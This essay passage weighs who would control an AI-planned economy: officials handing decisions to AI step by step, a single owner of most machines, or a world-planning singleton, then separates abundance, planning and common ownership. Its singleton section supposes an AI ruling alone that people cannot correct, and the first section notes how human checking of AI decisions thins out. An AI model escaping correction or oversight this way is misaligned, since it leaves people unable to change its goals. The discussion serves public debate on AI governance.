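Whether planning works is a separate question from who controls the plan. Technical systems could come to run an economy in at least three ways, and each would leave very different people in charge.

Officials might hand decisions to AI one at a time. A housing ministry could let AI sort applications, then decide them, then propose the rules and the budget. Each step might be sensible if the system made fewer mistakes than the staff. Parliament would still set the goals, but if a law said only that homes should go to those in greatest need, whoever designed the system would have to define "need". Voters could change the goals by electing a new government, as long as it still employed people who understood the system. Keeping that understanding could become difficult, because an official who checks 50 of the system's 10,000 daily decisions sees one in 200. This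 route is the easiest to imagine because it requires neither superintelligence nor a seizure of power. Laws could slow the handover by reserving some decisions, such as criminal sentencing, for people.

Direct allocation could also come about through concentrated ownership. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that Musk holds more than 80 per cent of the votes in SpaceX, which he defends as a way to protect long-term projects such as a colony on Mars. If one person controlled most of the world's productive machines in this way, that person would set the goals. The owner could give goods away, as parents do at home, so money might disappear without anyone else gaining a say. Other people could change the goals only through a state strong enough to tax, regulate or seize the company. That state would need soldiers and police who did not depend on the owner's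 machines.

Trammell and Patel think ordinary people might keep some power even if the economy no longer needed their work, because many of them could still do great damage, for example with engineered viruses. A reader who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that such viruses would threaten people more than they would threaten states that ran on machines, and that a state afraid of its citizens would have a reason to restrict them.

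A singleton could also plan the whole world's economy. Its goals would come from whoever created it, perhaps governments that signed a treaty or a project that had outgrown all its rivals. People could change those goals only by a procedure that the singleton allowed, since there would be no other country to move to or learn from. A treaty could give every nation a vote on how much weight the plan should give to hospitals, forests or space travel. If an AI ruled alone, much would depend on the values its makers had given it. Musk thinks humans are unlikely to be in charge in ten years, and hopes that a curious, truth-seeking AI will also care about people. If it doesn't, people may have no way to correct it.

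### Abundance, planning and common ownership

An economy could have abundance without planning or common ownership. Private companies could own all the robots, sell their products very cheaply and pay enough tax for everyone to live well. Musk's proposal for government cheques describes something similar for the years before money stops mattering.

The public could also own all the machines without planning what they make. Trammell and Patel imagine a state that owns all the capital but lets AI entrepreneurs compete, try out new products and respond to prices. Citizens would receive cash and decide what to buy.

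Planning doesn't require common ownership, since a single private owner could direct every factory by computer. Planning and public ownership together don't guarantee abundance, because the Soviet Union had both and its citizens still queued for meat.

Fresco's resource-based economy needs abundance, public ownership of the machines and a public vote on the plan. Its people would also have to agree on how to share things that remain scarce, such as beaches, without prices. Advanced AI could make abundance much more likely, but it would not by itself bring about public ownership or a vote.
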